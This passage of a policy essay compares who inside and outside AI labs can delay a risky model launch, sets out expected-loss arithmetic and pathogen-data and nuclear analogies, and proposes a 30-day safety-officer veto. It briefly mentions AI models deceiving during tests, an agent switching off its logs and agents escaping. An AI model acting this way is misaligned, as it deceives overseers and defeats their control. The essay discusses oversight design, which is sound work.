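so the launch should wait. But if the company would end up paying for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and waiting looks like a waste of $300 million. A chief executive could do this sum honestly, with all the facts, and still reach the wrong answer for everyone else. Putting the chief scientist in charge might mean a better estimate of the 2%, but the other numbers would stay the same.

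A safety officer also learns of the fault at once. At Anthropic, the launch would seem to need approval from both the officer and the chief executive, so the officer's refusal should delay it. Anthropic has committed to delaying a highly capable model until it can show that the risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon. With a rival a month away, the officer probably couldn't rely on that commitment. OpenAI's advisory group could only recommend a delay. At either company, the people who held up the launch would annoy colleagues who had worked on it for months and might reduce the value of their own shares. If the rival then launched first, everybody would see what the company had lost by waiting, but not the accident it had prevented.

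OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt the launch if someone told it in time. Anthropic's board and Trust might not hear about the launch until afterwards. If the executives argued that the rival would soon release something just as risky, the board and the Trust would have to approve any risk report that relied on that argument. But Anthropic publishes those reports every three to six months rather than with each launch, so the approval might not come before the launch next Tuesday. The trustees could call the directors they had elected and in theory replace them, but they would be unlikely to do so within a week. Directors and trustees would lose little money by stopping the launch, but they would have to overrule people who understood the model far better than they did and risk the kind of revolt that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

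METR or the UK institute might find the fault first if either was already testing the model. Otherwise they would depend on the lab to tell them. They could warn the executives, and perhaps the public if their agreement allowed it, but they would risk losing future access. An outside reviewer under Anthropic's policy has 30 days to comment on a risk report, so a review submitted on time could still arrive three weeks after the launch.

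California regulators would probably hear nothing beforehand. The state's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The EU's AI Office would get a report on the model around the time of its release and could demand changes later. Officials in Washington might step in, as they did twice in the summer, if someone alerted them.

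A regulator loses almost nothing by stopping a launch, which creates the opposite problem of too much caution. If the chance of an accident were 0.1% instead of 2%, the expected damage would be $50 million, well below the $400 million cost of waiting, so the launch should go ahead. But an official might well block it anyway, because they would be blamed for an accident and get no credit for a smooth launch.

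### Insiders or outsiders?

Insiders found the fault in that example, and in practice they usually will. They know which odd results to worry about and can act on them the same day. An outside body needs time to understand a system, and the system may be out of date by then. An outside body can also make serious mistakes, as the US government did when it held up tuberculosis research for more than a year.

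A more serious worry is that a government with the power to block dangerous models could also block a model because of a political dispute with its developer. Early in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. Anyone designing a powerful AI regulator should assume that people they distrust will eventually run it.

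The argument against giving insiders safety authority is that they would be judging their own work, which is a problem even if they are honest. Anthropic's staff may not have meant to mislead anyone with the August risk report that METR criticized. People who have spent months on a model and believe it will do good tend to read ambiguous results in its favour.

Biologists have argued about this for longer than AI researchers have, and one proposal tries to keep the advantages of both sides. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a small part of the data that AI models could learn from to help design dangerous viruses. It sorts new data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest includes measurements of which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread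 more easily.

One proposal for governing pathogen data would have a neutral arbiter enforce the rules, one that is "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons". The proposal accepts that self-regulation protects academic freedom and keeps politicians out, but argues that it gives too much authority to people who aren't objective enough about the research they oversee. It recommends an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Researchers would classify their own data first, and a local or regional committee would check the classification. The most worrying experiments would go to the Board.

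The proposal addresses the usual complaints about outsiders quite well. Officials would have to decide by a deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would list specific virus families, types of data and amounts of data, which leaves less room for favouritism than asking whether a result was "reasonably anticipated". They would also bind everyone, including private companies. By contrast, the third-party review body in the July 2026 policy on pathogen research only makes recommendations, and only about government-funded work.

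A Pathogen Data Board would be weaker on neutrality because the government would create it and presumably choose its members. The nuclear Safety Board was also independent by law, but it still ran short of members. A Pathogen Data Board would need fixed terms, its own funding and a rule that lets members stay until their replacements arrive.

An arbiter for AI launches would have a harder job, because nobody can yet write equally objective rules for when an agent is safe. Anthropic admits that it can't say in much detail in advance which tests will settle the question. It asks instead for a strong argument that a model is safe, and it writes in its safety policy that the best system would probably have third parties decide whether each leading developer's arguments are adequate. That seems right, because if the same body judges every lab, a lab that waits six weeks for a repair knows that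 its rival can't skip the same repair.

Until such a body exists, the most promising arrangement would let insiders make the fast decision, which is easy to reverse, and leave the slow one to people with less to gain. A safety officer inside the lab could delay any launch for, say, 30 days without anyone's permission. Only an independent board committee could overrule or dismiss the officer, and it would have to give its written reasons to an outside evaluator. The officer might sometimes be wrong, and a month's delay might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but an officer who kept raising false alarms would soon lose the committee's support.

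### Where biology and nuclear work mislead

A funder can discipline a biologist by withholding a grant. Nobody has similar power over the leading AI labs, which get their money from customers and investors, so only a law that applies to everyone could serve the same purpose. Congress also can't reorganize Anthropic or OpenAI the way it divided the Atomic Energy Commission, because the government doesn't own them.

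Nuclear regulators can also work from settled physics. Two inspectors calculating how much plutonium is safe to keep in one place will get the same answer. No one can calculate whether an AI agent will switch off its logs, and many of the people best able to make an educated guess work for the labs, which pay far more than a government can. Outside evaluators face the same shortage of experts. This shortage is the best reason to give insiders a large role, even in a system where others make the final decision.

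NASA's example is also less reassuring than it looks. In 2006 no competitor was about to launch a shuttle, so a delay was expensive and embarrassing but would not let a rival overtake NASA. Nobody has shown that an independent technical authority would resist pressure for long inside a company whose rival was a month behind.

In one way, though, AI should be easier to control than a virus or a reactor. A lab that keeps a model on its own computers can offer it to a few thousand customers first, watch what happens and switch it off within minutes. This doesn't help with a model people have already downloaded, or an agent that has escaped. But in an ordinary launch, a lab would lose far less by stopping after a small first release than by cancelling just before a big one, so whoever holds the authority to stop would be more likely to use it.
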